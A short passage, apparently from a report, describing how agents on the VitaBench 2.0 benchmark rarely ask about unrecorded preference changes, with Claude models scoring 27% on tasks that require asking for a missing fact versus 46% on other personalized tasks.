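Some preference changes never appear in the records. In VitaBench 2.0, for example, a customer's preferences during pregnancy lapse when the pregnancy ends, even if she never mentions that it has ended. Asking her may then be the only way to find out, but current agents are poor at recognizing when they need to ask. Claude models averaged 27% on tasks where they had to obtain a missing fact before acting, such as whether a meeting was in the morning or the afternoon, compared with 46% on the benchmark's other personalized tasks.
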